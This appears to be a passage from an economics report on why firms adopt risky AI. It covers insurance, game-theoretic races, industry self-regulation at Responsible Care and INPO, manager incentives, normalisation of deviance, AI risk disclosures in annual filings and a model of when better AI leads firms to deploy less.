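### Whether uninsured firms hold back

CSIS argues that for many American firms, being unable to insure an activity amounts to a ban, and that insurers' withdrawal will slow the adoption of AI. It cites the 2012 Western sanctions, which stopped most tankers from carrying Iranian oil by denying them insurance. But nearly all major oil ports require tankers to have such insurance, and no comparable rule applies to most firms that want to use AI. The comparison fits better where a firm's customers require proof of insurance.

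Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, tested the idea in a simulation where a language model made decisions for 300 firms over 300 days. It chose whether each firm used AI and, in one version, whether the firm insured against the losses. By the end, 84.4% of firms had adopted AI when they could buy insurance, compared with 75.0% when they could not. On average, 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance and 4.3 without.

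These results come from simulated firms, and the language model's choices may not reflect how managers weigh the risk of ruin. Yuan and colleagues ran each version only three times. They also held moral hazard constant, so the simulation cannot show whether insured firms would become more careless. It does illustrate the benign effect of insurance, in which firms adopt something useful because a bad accident will no longer ruin them. Even in the simulation, three-quarters of the firms adopted AI without insurance.

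The evidence is mixed on whether a lack of insurance slows firms' adoption of AI. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which 60% of business leaders said they had deliberately slowed their use of AI because they feared errors and malfunctions, and another in which over 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. But leaders who fear errors may not be holding back because they lack insurance, and those who want cover may not be willing to wait for it. Business spending on frontier AI rose by more than 300% in 2025, but most firms' existing policies did not yet exclude AI, so the increase does not prove that firms are happy to adopt it uninsured.

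The developers provide clearer evidence. OpenAI has kept selling its models although it has $300 million of cover and faces claims that CSIS puts in the billions, and Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds. Both companies can raise far more money than a small business can. Insurers' retreat will probably slow adoption more among small firms and firms whose customers demand insurance than among large firms with strong reasons to adopt.

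An AI exclusion would not change how the firm in the running example treats the $10 billion disaster, because the firm would not have bought cover for it anyway. But the firm would now have to pay for smaller accidents itself, such as those costing $20 million or $200 million. Exclusions should therefore make firms more careful about losses they can afford, but do little to deter them from risking disasters that would bankrupt them.

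## Why firms that want restraint fail to agree on it

Firms that fear a disaster may all be willing to hold back if their rivals do the same, and still all go ahead. Sometimes this happens only because each firm doubts that the others will hold back, and the firms need reassurance. In other cases each firm would profit from breaking any agreement they made, so they need a penalty for cheating.

### When one firm's safety depends on another's

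In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in Scotland. The bomb was in a suitcase checked in at Malta, and nobody inspected the suitcase when it changed planes in Frankfurt and London. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags still faces danger from bags transferred from airlines that do not. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) models such cases.

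In the version with two firms, each decides whether to pay c for a precaution. A firm without it suffers a loss L from its own failure with probability p, and passes a loss on to its neighbour with probability q. The precaution removes both risks but does not protect the firm from a neighbour that hasn't taken it. Two failures do no more damage to a firm than one.

Suppose L is $100 million, p is 0.2 and q is 0.3. A firm's expected costs, in millions of dollars, are:

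| | Neighbour protects | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm protects | c | c + 30 |
| Firm does not | 20 | 44 |

If neither the firm nor its neighbour protects, the firm's expected loss is $44 million. Its own failures account for $20 million and its neighbour's for $24 million, counting the neighbour's only in the 80% of cases where the firm has not already caused the loss itself. If the neighbour protects, the precaution is worth taking whenever it costs less than pL, or $20 million. If the neighbour does not, it is worth taking only if it costs less than pL(1 − q), or $14 million, because the neighbour's failure may cause the loss anyway.

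When protection costs $16 million, each firm protects itself if it expects its neighbour to, but not otherwise. Each pays $16 million if both protect and expects to lose $44 million if neither does. This is an assurance game, in which each firm would show restraint if it were confident that the others would too.

If the precaution costs $30 million, a firm saves $10 million by going without it when its neighbour takes it, and $16 million when its neighbour does not. Both firms therefore go without and expect to lose $44 million each, although both could have been safe for $30 million each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by not restraining itself whatever the others do, though all would gain if all held back.

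In the assurance game, a firm protects itself if it sees more than a one in three chance that its neighbour will. A credible announcement might be enough, and once both firms have protected themselves, neither has a reason to stop. In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm saves $10 million by cheating even when it is sure its neighbour will protect itself. Making both firms protect themselves would take a fine of just over $16 million in the prisoner's dilemma, compared with just over $2 million in the assurance game.

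Kunreuther and Heal also consider insurance. If the neighbour remained careless, an insurer that covered only one firm would cut that firm's premium by just $14 million for taking the precaution. An insurer that covered both could require both to take it, and would then save $44 million on each. Making firms liable for the losses they cause their neighbours would also work if courts could trace those losses, but investigators needed many months to establish where the Lockerbie suitcase came from.

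The number of firms matters when one failure can spread to everyone, as a virus can on a computer network. With ten connected firms and the same probabilities, a firm would pay up to $14 million for protection if one other firm were careless, but only about $0.8 million if all nine were. If the precaution costs $5 million, a firm takes it as long as no more than three of the other nine go without. Once seven firms have protected themselves, none of them gains by stopping and the other three gain by joining, so anyone who wants all ten protected has to persuade seven. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther 2003) studies when protection by some firms leads the rest to follow in this way. But if the precaution costs $16 million, a single firm that refuses is enough to make the other nine give it up.

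### Doubt and temptation in the running example

Suppose the firm with $500 million in assets has an identical rival. Each gains $6 million from the dangerous technology, expects to lose $10 million in a disaster, and loses $20 million of business if only the other adopts. Their expected gains and losses also depend on whether a firm that adopts alone wins the other's $20 million, which the example does not yet include.

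| Firm's expected result | Rival holds back | Rival adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 0 | −$20 million |
| Adopts, and cannot win the rival's business | −$4 million | −$4 million |
| Adopts, and can win the rival's business | +$16 million | −$4 million |

If a lone adopter cannot win the business, perhaps because customers would stop buying, the firms are in an assurance game. Each holds back if it thinks the other is less than 20% likely to adopt. If a lone adopter takes the whole $20 million, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and both would be tempted to break an agreement to hold back. The assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when a lone adopter can win more than $4 million.

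### "Someone else will do it anyway"

A firm may also think that its restraint would achieve nothing. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), a page written mainly by Katja Grace, gives two reasons why people who do not want human extinction might still deploy AI that could cause it. One is that most of the harm falls on others. In one of Grace's examples, a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a new model is the one that will threaten humanity. The developer values humanity's future highly, but less than ten times as much as a career. The expected loss from deploying the model is therefore less than a tenth of a career to the developer, who goes ahead if cancelling the project would be a greater loss.

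Grace's other reason is replacement. If others will take the same action anyway, any one person adds less harm by taking it, and may add none. Many people could then each deploy a system that none of them would have deployed if the decision had been theirs alone.

Whether this excuse is sound depends on how much of the firm's business others would take over and how careful they would be. In the running example, the firm's adoption would cause $200 million of expected harm. The table shows how much of that harm the firm would prevent by holding back.

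| What rivals do | Harm prevented |
|---|---|
| Take over all its business, with the same danger | Nothing |
| Take over 80% of it, with the same danger | $40 million |
| Take over all of it, with half the danger | $100 million |
| Take over all of it, with twice the danger | −$200 million |

If a small camera maker had given up sales at the time of the Mirai botnet, its competitors would have picked up nearly all of them. When 3M stopped selling PFOA to DuPont, DuPont replaced the whole supply by making its own. But in Texas, replacement reduced the harm, because cleaner firms took over most of the production that small oil producers lost.

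The argument that a competitor would cause the same harm anyway is much weaker as an excuse for skipping a precaution. If DuPont had bought the incinerator, no competitor would have released the same pollution over West Virginia in its place.

The argument that one firm's withdrawal makes little difference is weak when each firm adds its own risk. If ten firms each have an independent 2% risk of causing serious harm, the chance that at least one of them does so is 18.3%. If one firm withdraws and nobody expands to replace it, that chance falls to 16.6%, so the withdrawal removes most of that firm's 2%.

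Even a rival that fully replaces a firm that holds back needs time to do so. In the AGI example, where research halves the danger every three and a half years, a rival that needs one more year to deploy would run a 16.4% chance of disaster instead of 20%. That year is worth about $7 billion to each firm. The delay helps only if somebody uses the year for safety research and the rival adopts the results.

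In an assurance game, as in Tan's race, a firm's belief that the other will go ahead can be self-fulfilling. Both firms would have held back if either had convinced the other that it would. A firm that cites its rivals' plans as a reason to proceed should therefore ask whether those plans depend on its own, though it has a financial reason not to.

### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Writers on AI often describe the race between companies or countries as a prisoner's dilemma, as in the title of a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that the label is wrong if the danger is large enough.

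In the essay's model, two sides decide whether to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If neither builds it, nothing changes. If the technology proves safe, the side that builds it first gains W and the other loses W. If it proves unsafe, both lose D. When both race, each has an even chance of being first. If one side races, the other always does better by racing than by waiting because, as in Tan's model, the size of the disaster cancels out once a rival is sure to deploy.

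The games differ in what a side does if the other holds back. With π as the chance that the technology is safe, building it alone is a bad bet when

(1 − π) · D > π · W

which is the same as

1 − π > W / (W + D)

When the chance of disaster is above a certain threshold, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, so the race is an assurance game. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

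Tan's example contains both games. In the suicide region, each firm deploys only because it fears the other will, so the two could escape the race if each trusted the other to hold back. Above that region, up to the planner's threshold of $112.5 billion, a firm would deploy even without a rival, so an agreement would need enforcement.

Two writers think any agreement on AGI would fail. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without using them and can retaliate if attacked. He argues that building AGI is the same act as using it, so a side that discovers a rival's secret project too late cannot respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a few months' delay could leave a country permanently behind, which would make any treaty unstable.

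The essay is right that the crossover depends only on W and D, not on how bad losing is. How bad losing is does, however, affect how much the sides can doubt each other before an agreement fails. The table shows the probability a side must assign to the other racing before it does better to race too, assuming that a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good.

| Chance of disaster | If losing is as bad as winning is good | If losing is five times as bad |
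|---|---|---|
| 5% | Races in any case | Races in any case |
| 12% | 19% | 7% |
| 20% | 56% | 29% |
| 30% | 74% | 49% |

At a 12% chance of disaster, a side that greatly fears losing would abandon the agreement if it saw even a one in ten chance of a secret project. The essay is right that such a race is not a prisoner's dilemma, and its author accepts that verification and assurance are the hard part. Ash and Aschenbrenner's objection is best understood as a claim that no verification could be good enough. Whether that is true depends on how easily a large AI project can be hidden, which cannot be worked out from the algebra.

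The prize, W, could also be larger than the essay assumes. A reader commenting on it points out that superintelligence might let an individual decision-maker live almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. That would raise W, so the danger would have to be greater before that person preferred to wait. An essay in TIME similarly argues that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a great deal. It also argues that competitors can talk to each other, make commitments and check whether others keep them.

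Other critics argue that racing is unwise even for a purely selfish country. Racing raises the chance of disaster because it leaves less time for safety research and may make nuclear war more likely. Winning may also be worth less than racers expect, because the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else. If winning were worth half as much, the crossover in the example would fall from 10% to about 5%. International cooperation could also bring most of the benefits at much lower risk. The first two points apply even to a country that distrusts its rivals. The third is a weaker reason for one country to stop, because it assumes an agreement that the country may be unable to get.

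### What Responsible Care achieved

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Polls found that Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. The share with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In 1989 the industry's American trade association launched a programme called Responsible Care and required all its members, eventually about 180 companies, to adopt it.

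The programme had more than 100 recommended practices but set no targets for emissions. A company could have met the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled none for falling short when King and Lenox studied the programme in the late 1990s for *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. One board member called this a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified a collective action problem in the programme, because every company benefits from the industry's better reputation whether or not it has paid to improve its own plants.

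King and Lenox compared members with non-members, using the toxic emissions that 3,606 American plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier than others in their sectors, and they then improved more slowly than non-members. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, but after 1990 non-members began improving faster while members improved no faster than before.

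The difference was no longer statistically clear when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms. That test had little data, because it relied on the few firms that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at first and so looked dirtier than they were. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about concluding that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it did not speed it up.

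Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate the programme's effect from the kind of company that joins. If a company joins because of local pressure over its plant in New Jersey, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too, although nothing has changed there. They used such pressures on a company's other plants to compare members and non-members more fairly. In data on 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership did not reduce pollution relative to a plant's size. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution was 7% to 9% higher than that of similar non-members, a difference larger than the average annual decline of 6%.

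The results for accidents were different. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. Another method gave an estimate of 0.66 accidents, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Sharing good practice is enough when a precaution already pays for itself, but it gives a company no reason to take a precaution whose benefits go to its neighbours.

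### How nuclear operators inspected one another

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 threatened every American utility that owned a reactor, because the public and the government might not tolerate another accident anywhere. That December, the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how the industry transformed its safety standards after the accident, largely by regulating itself.

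*Changing Business as Usual* (US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2011) describes how INPO worked some thirty years later. A team of about 20 people inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for one inspection. Each inspection took five to six weeks, including two at the site.

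The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president met privately with the chief executives of the 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown. The industry's insurer also saw the grades and charged better plants lower premiums. A utility that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally strict oversight, and none had tried.

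INPO established its authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. From 1984 its inspectors reported serious safety problems, including employees asleep on the job. INPO was not satisfied with the utility's response, and its concerns led the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, to order the plant to shut down. An industry panel that INPO convened then condemned the utility's plan for reopening the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs.

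Reactors have since had fewer automatic emergency shutdowns, and the commission credits INPO with part of the improvement. INPO's share is hard to measure because, unlike in the chemical industry, there is no group of non-members to compare. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* also notes that the accident led to more government rules and stricter enforcement. The Union of Concerned Scientists has criticised some INPO inspections as not rigorous enough and questioned whether an organisation paid by the industry can be impartial. INPO has kept its official role and helped prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

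### Why the results differed

The two industries had a similar motive. A disaster at one company had hurt all of them, and the public treated each industry as a single group. They differed mainly in what happened to a member that did little:

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | About 180 companies | 26 utilities |
| Who checked | Each company checked itself | Outside inspectors, every two years |
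| What a poor performer faced | Offers of help | Questions from other chief executives, higher premiums, the federal regulator |
| Competition between members | Strong | Limited by regulation |

There were only 26 utilities, so every chief executive could know which plants were failing. Because the government limited competition between them, a utility that spent more on safety was less likely to lose business to one that spent less. INPO could inform the federal regulator, so it did not need to punish anyone itself. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from well-informed outsiders.

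Sharing a reputation does not necessarily lead firms to agree on restraint, because they may be able to protect it in other ways. King and Lenox point out that a chemical company's pollution hurt other members of its trade association only by harming the industry's image. An association can improve that image through advertising and lobbying without reducing pollution. A utility could not deal with a reactor meltdown that way.

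The Deepwater Horizon commission viewed Responsible Care more favourably, repeating an analysis that credited the programme's success to leading executives pressing their peers. That pressure may have helped prevent accidents, but the pollution studies found no sign of success. The programme later moved closer to the nuclear model. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, it has required independent certification of every member since 2005.

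### Competition law

Chemical companies could not easily have copied all of INPO's methods. King and Lenox note that antitrust law often limits how far rivals can punish one another for breaking an agreement. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could require its members to screen all bags and to refuse transfers from airlines that did not. That might end the prisoner's dilemma, but a joint refusal to deal with a competitor can also break antitrust law.

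An agreement to delay or refuse a technology directly reduces what customers can buy, so it is harder to defend than an agreement to share safety information. This applies to AI developers as much as to oil companies.

Competition authorities have good reason to be suspicious of agreements to refuse a technology. In the version of the running example where the firm keeps only 2.2% of the total gain, the technology is worth about $273 million and its expected harm is $200 million. Firms that agreed to refuse it would each avoid an expected loss of $4 million, but society would lose the $73 million difference. The firms could sincerely describe their agreement as a safety measure. To tell such an agreement from a useful one, officials would need good estimates of customers' gains and the likely harm.

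The presidential commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster recommended that the oil industry set up a safety institute modelled on the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Oil & Gas Journal observed that joint action raises greater antitrust concerns for oil executives than for regulated utilities. Oil companies also use more varied equipment than nuclear utilities, move between sites, and fear that inspectors from rival companies would learn their secrets.

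A government can remove some of these obstacles. The US government manages the oil under federal waters, and the commission pointed out that it could make membership of a safety institute a condition of drilling there. Companies could not then gain by staying out, and members would not have to organise a boycott of those that did. A government can also require the precaution. In the example where protection costs $30 million, a rule that both firms obeyed would save each an expected $14 million, and neither would have to trust or punish the other.

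The commission also warned against leaving the task to industry alone. When political opposition blocked regulation of toxic ash from coal-fired power stations, the US Environmental Protection Agency stepped back and the electricity companies adopted a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash in Tennessee failed and released more than a billion gallons of it.

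## How companies weigh the risks of adopting AI

In a real company, gains and losses fall to different people, whereas the decision rule treats the firm as a single person who receives every gain and bears every loss. A manager who introduces an AI system may earn a bonus this year, while a successor, the shareholders or the customers bear the losses from an accident five years later. People inside a firm can therefore expect serious harm and still have little influence on what the firm does.

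### Who gains and who pays inside a firm

Investment funds are a simple case because managers' results are easy to measure. *Nickels versus Black Swans* (Malliaris and Yan, 2008) explains why fund managers who worry about their reputations favour strategies that earn a little most of the time and occasionally lose a great deal. *The Cost of Reputation* (2009), a post on the economics blog The Baseline Scenario, describes how such managers earn well in decent years, lose their clients' money in a bad one and then start a new fund.

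An AI system can save a company money in most years and still lose money on average. Suppose it saves the company $1 million in a year without an accident and costs it $30 million in a year with one, and the chance of an accident is 5% a year. The company loses an average of $550,000 a year. But a manager who stays in the job for four years has an 81% chance of leaving before any accident, and can then show the next employer four years of savings.

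A precaution looks bad for the same reason. A safeguard that cost $1 million a year and prevented the accident would save the company $1.5 million a year on average, but in nineteen years out of twenty the manager who bought it could point only to the cost. A company can reduce the problem by holding back part of each bonus for several years, though it then has to work out who made the decision.

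### Failing alone and failing with everyone

Concern for reputation can also lead managers to copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial information of their own, as Scharfstein and Stein (1990) show in *Herd Behavior and Investment*. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each has some private information about the project, and able managers have better information. Managers do not know how able they are, and employers judge them by their choices and the results. Able managers tend to see the same evidence, so they also tend to make the same mistakes. A manager who fails alone therefore looks less able than one who fails alongside the other, which gives the second manager a reason to copy the first.

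Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on that paper, show that managers may copy one another even if able managers' mistakes are unrelated. In an example that applies their equations to invented numbers, an AI project has a 60% chance of success. Half of all managers are able and judge such projects correctly 80% of the time, while the rest are right half the time, so a manager picked at random is right 65% of the time. The first manager judges the project favourably, which raises its estimated chance of success to 74%, and invests.

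The second manager judges the investment unfavourably, which cancels out the first manager's favourable opinion and returns the chance of success to 60%. Employers initially put the probability that a manager is able at 50%. They raise it to 62% if they see the manager make the right call and lower it to 29% if they see a wrong one. The second manager can expect an estimate of 48% by investing and only 42% by refusing, and therefore invests against their own judgement.

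If success brings a firm $10 million and failure costs it $20 million, the first manager's investment has an expected gain of $2.1 million and the second's has an expected loss of $2 million. The second manager would have invested whether their own opinion was favourable or not, so the third manager learns nothing from that choice and faces the same decision. After ten firms have adopted the system, the only evidence in its favour is still the first manager's opinion. If success is worth $15 million, copying does no damage, because the second firm's owners would also want to invest.

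Managers who adopt AI can reasonably expect that if they fail, others will too, since three suppliers provide the models behind most business deployments. Copying can also affect how long a project lasts. Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev argue that managers may put off abandoning a failed project until a shock to the whole industry lets them "blend in with the crowd". A company's continued spending on AI is therefore weak evidence that its managers still believe in it. These theories are about managers in general, and none measures how many AI purchases are imitation. A firm may also copy an early adopter because that adopter knows more.

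### How a clean record lowers the standard

The managers in these examples know the risks, but in other organisations, people who once recognised a danger come to see it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her study of the space shuttle Challenger. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) traces the process through three disasters.

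Before Challenger's last flight, engineers had seen hot gas erode the O-rings that sealed the shuttle's booster rockets. Every shuttle that returned safely made the erosion look more acceptable. The launch schedule was slipping, and people who urged caution now had to prove that a flight was unsafe. On 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching the next morning because they feared the seals would fail in freezing weather. Managers overruled them, and all seven astronauts aboard died.

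Operators at Three Mile Island had for years handled small faults with informal workarounds that they did not systematically report. When a valve stuck open in 1979, they faced a combination of faults that their training had not covered. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the plane's nose down in rare situations. Boeing gradually gave the software more authority and let it rely on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) add in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing pointed regulators to the system's good record on a military tanker, although it worked differently on the MAX.

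A record without disasters can be evidence that a technology is safe, so Barkett and colleagues go a little too far in calling that inference logically invalid. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology stays the same, so people are right to become more confident as years pass without a disaster. A clean record is a much poorer guide when the technology or its use keeps changing. Suppose a firm gives an AI agent wider access every three months, and the chance of a serious accident is 0.1% in the first quarter and doubles each quarter after that. About 97% of such firms would get through five quarters without an accident, but the risk in the sixth would be 3.2%, 32 times what it was at the start.

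Liability has less effect on managers who have stopped seeing a danger. If the managers in the running example believe that they add 0.02 percentage points of risk instead of two, they expect a loss of only $2 million even if the firm must pay for all the harm, and they adopt the technology. Barkett and colleagues recommend measures that address the belief itself. A company would need new evidence of safety before each wider release and would have to answer objections in writing. People whose managers are not under pressure to launch could stop a release.

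Their evidence comes from three organisations that ended in disaster, so it cannot show how many others drifted in the same way without a disaster. They cite a review of 33 studies that found the same process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail, but they concede that "consistency is not proof". Their argument is mainly about AI developers, but it should also apply to an adopting firm that keeps widening what its AI systems may do, though nobody has studied such a firm in comparable detail.

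People can also worry about a harm and still miss it. Kroll and colleagues describe an American system that chose which patients should receive extra care, using past healthcare costs to measure how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care for equivalent conditions, so the system underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been explicitly concerned about bias.

### AI risks in annual reports

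A company can also respond to a warning by disclosing it as a risk. Public companies in the United States must describe their most significant risks in an annual filing called a 10-K. A company can be sued or penalized for leaving out a risk, but disclosing one does not commit it to any action.

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, searched more than 30,000 of these filings, from over 7,000 companies, for words connected with AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI among their risks rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024. The researchers also checked whether each company mentioned AI in the part of the filing that describes its business. Their figures for 2024 imply four groups:

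| Share of all companies, 2024 | Mentioned AI as a risk | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned AI in describing the business | 17% | 7% |
| Did not | 26% | 50% |

About 71% of the companies for which AI matters commercially (the top row) mentioned it as a risk, compared with 34% of those in the bottom row. This gap could arise because firms adopt AI despite their worries, or because lawyers add a standard paragraph wherever the company uses AI.

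The wording of the filings suggests that lawyers shaped them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found that general, hypothetical language was common. On average, a filing had eleven sentences about legal risks such as new regulation, eight about competition, five about wider harms such as fraud and bias, and two about reputation. The competition risks included adopting AI too slowly, which the decision rule counts in L, the loss from holding back while rivals adopt. None of the 50 companies mentioned job losses or environmental harm from AI. The law requires companies to disclose only risks to themselves and their investors, so a filing can be complete without mentioning any external loss.

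In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) looked for acknowledgements of specific harms from AI, not just any mention of it. They studied the 100 largest listed companies in the world and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including every company's annual report, and used a language model to compare them with a list of 24 AI risks. People then checked each result.

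Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged none of the 24 risks. Among the largest 1,000, an estimated 62% acknowledged none, plus or minus eight percentage points. The top 100 mentioned discrimination most often (41%), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35%) and fraud (29%). The two studies conflict less than their headline figures suggest, because a company that warns only about the cost of complying with AI laws counts as disclosing a risk in the first study but would not in the second.

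Saeri and colleagues also compared the companies' answers with the views of 272 experts on AI risk. They found no relationship between how severe the experts thought a risk was and how many companies acknowledged it. None of the top 100 acknowledged the risk that companies might race to release AI at the expense of safety, which the experts placed among the most severe. Companies were more likely to mention risks to which their own sector was vulnerable. The decision rule would predict this, because those harms are more likely to fall on the company. Even so, companies in the most vulnerable sectors failed to mention 77% of those risks.

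As DuPont's case showed, managers may be concerned about a risk that their company has not disclosed, and they may not be acting on one that it has. The researchers invited 178 companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied. Of the top 100, 71 reported some kind of precaution, usually without linking it to a particular risk, so outsiders could not judge whether it was adequate.

Disclosure can change companies' behaviour when they must publish comparable figures. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of a British law that made listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar companies elsewhere in Europe. When a company states only that AI may cause harm, investors have no such figure to follow from year to year.

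### How much AI companies use

The share of American companies with at least 250 employees that used AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August, according to US Census Bureau data that Saeri and colleagues cite. Among businesses of all sizes, 22% used AI in August. In April, 23% had said they expected to be using it within six months, so businesses were broadly carrying out their plans. The usage figures count any use in the previous two weeks, from a chatbot that drafts emails to a system that runs a warehouse.

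In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how deeply large American companies had adopted AI. They extracted the paragraphs about AI from the companies' 10-K filings for 2016 to 2025 and had a language model score each company from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant no sign of current use, even if the company named AI as a risk. A 4 meant the company used AI in production and expected a financial result, and a 5 meant AI was central to the business.

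In 2025, 11% of the companies scored 5, 10% scored 4, and 18% scored 1. The share scoring 4 or 5 had risen from 5% in 2022 to 21%, and technology companies made up two-thirds of that group. Most other companies were exploring AI or using it in particular products and processes without claiming much financial effect. The scores are based on what companies chose to tell investors, but they agreed well with Census data on which industries used AI most.

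Profit margins did not rise steadily with AI use. Technology companies with a score of 3 had an average margin of 12.4%, compared with 14.4% for those with no sign of use and 17.4% for those with a score of 5. Yu and colleagues found no link between adoption and revenue per employee, and they do not claim that AI caused the differences in profit. Companies that keep adopting AI through the middle stage may expect gains later or may be copying one another, but the scores cannot be used to distinguish these motives.

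More direct evidence suggests that some companies know they are taking risks. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 74% of organisations gave AI agents more access than they needed and only 22% applied their access rules consistently. If the respondents answered for their own organisations, most had identified a danger they had not removed. IBM, which sells security services, found that 97% of organisations that reported a security incident involving AI lacked proper controls on access to it. Because that figure covers only organisations that reported an incident, it does not show how common poor controls are or how much they raise the risk.

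### When better AI leads a firm to use less of it

Fear of a breach can also lead a firm to limit its use of AI. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* includes a model in which a company chooses how widely to deploy AI and how much to spend on defending it. The company responds to a more capable AI system by deploying AI less widely, a result called the deployment paradox. A more capable system is more productive, but the company also gives it more data and more freedom to act, so an attacker who takes control of it can do more damage.

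Let k be the system's capability, r the company's readiness to use AI, and b the severity of a breach. If breaches were impossible, the company would choose a deployment level of k + r. With breaches, and with the best level of spending on defence, it chooses

k + r + 1 − 2√(b · k)

The benefit of a better system rises in proportion to k, while the cost of breaches and defence rises with the square root of k, steeply at first and then more slowly. When k is less than b, improving the system adds more cost than benefit, so the company cuts back. The formula applies when b · k is greater than 1. Otherwise, defence is not worth paying for, and the company chooses r + k · (1 − b).

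The table shows the chosen level of deployment when r is 2. The values of b come from IBM's estimates of what a data breach cost in each industry in 2024, scaled so that the average across all industries is 1.

| Capability (k) | Retail (b = 0.71) | Finance (b = 1.25) | Healthcare (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 | 1.88 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 2.62 | 1.84 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.08 | 2.13 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 1.68 |

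The retailer uses more AI with every improvement. The healthcare company deploys a third less AI when capability rises from 0.5 to 2. Profit in the model is half the square of the deployment level, so this company would earn 1.13 with the old system and 0.50 with the new one, and would refuse the upgrade. The finance company would also refuse it, by a small margin. Both would accept a system with a capability of 5, so their restraint is temporary if AI keeps improving and nothing else changes.

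The paradox requires several conditions:

- A breach is costly enough that b is above 1, but not so costly that the company would avoid AI altogether.
- The system's capability is still below b.
- The company gives more capable systems wider access. If it gave each system only the access that its task required, the paradox would disappear.
- The company has no rivals that would take its business if it kept the old system.

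The company also counts only its own losses. If a breach at the finance company cost outsiders as much as it cost the company, a regulator who could limit deployment but not control spending on defence would choose a deployment level of 0.26 when k is 2, while the company would choose 1.84. A firm can therefore be visibly cautious and still use far more AI than is best for society as a whole. These figures are illustrative, because no dataset records how much authority companies give AI systems as the systems improve.

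### Restraint in practice

Some companies have limited their employees' use of AI. In 2023 Samsung barred staff from using tools such as ChatGPT on company devices after employees had entered confidential code. The ban protected Samsung itself from losing its secrets. In the survey mentioned earlier, 60% of business leaders reported slowing their use of AI, but they may still be spending more on it every year.

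Banks look like the clearest case of caution in Yu and colleagues' scores. In 2025, 85% of them scored 3, 8% scored 4 and none scored 5, whereas 70% of software companies scored 5. Banks have a lot to lose from a breach, but their strict regulators or old computer systems could also explain the pattern. Other sectors fit the deployment paradox badly. About 31% of companies in healthcare equipment and services scored 4 or 5, compared with 12% of retailers, although breaches cost far more in healthcare. Adoption also rose in every broad sector after 2022, while AI systems were becoming much more capable. If the paradox has affected large companies, it has only slowed their adoption.

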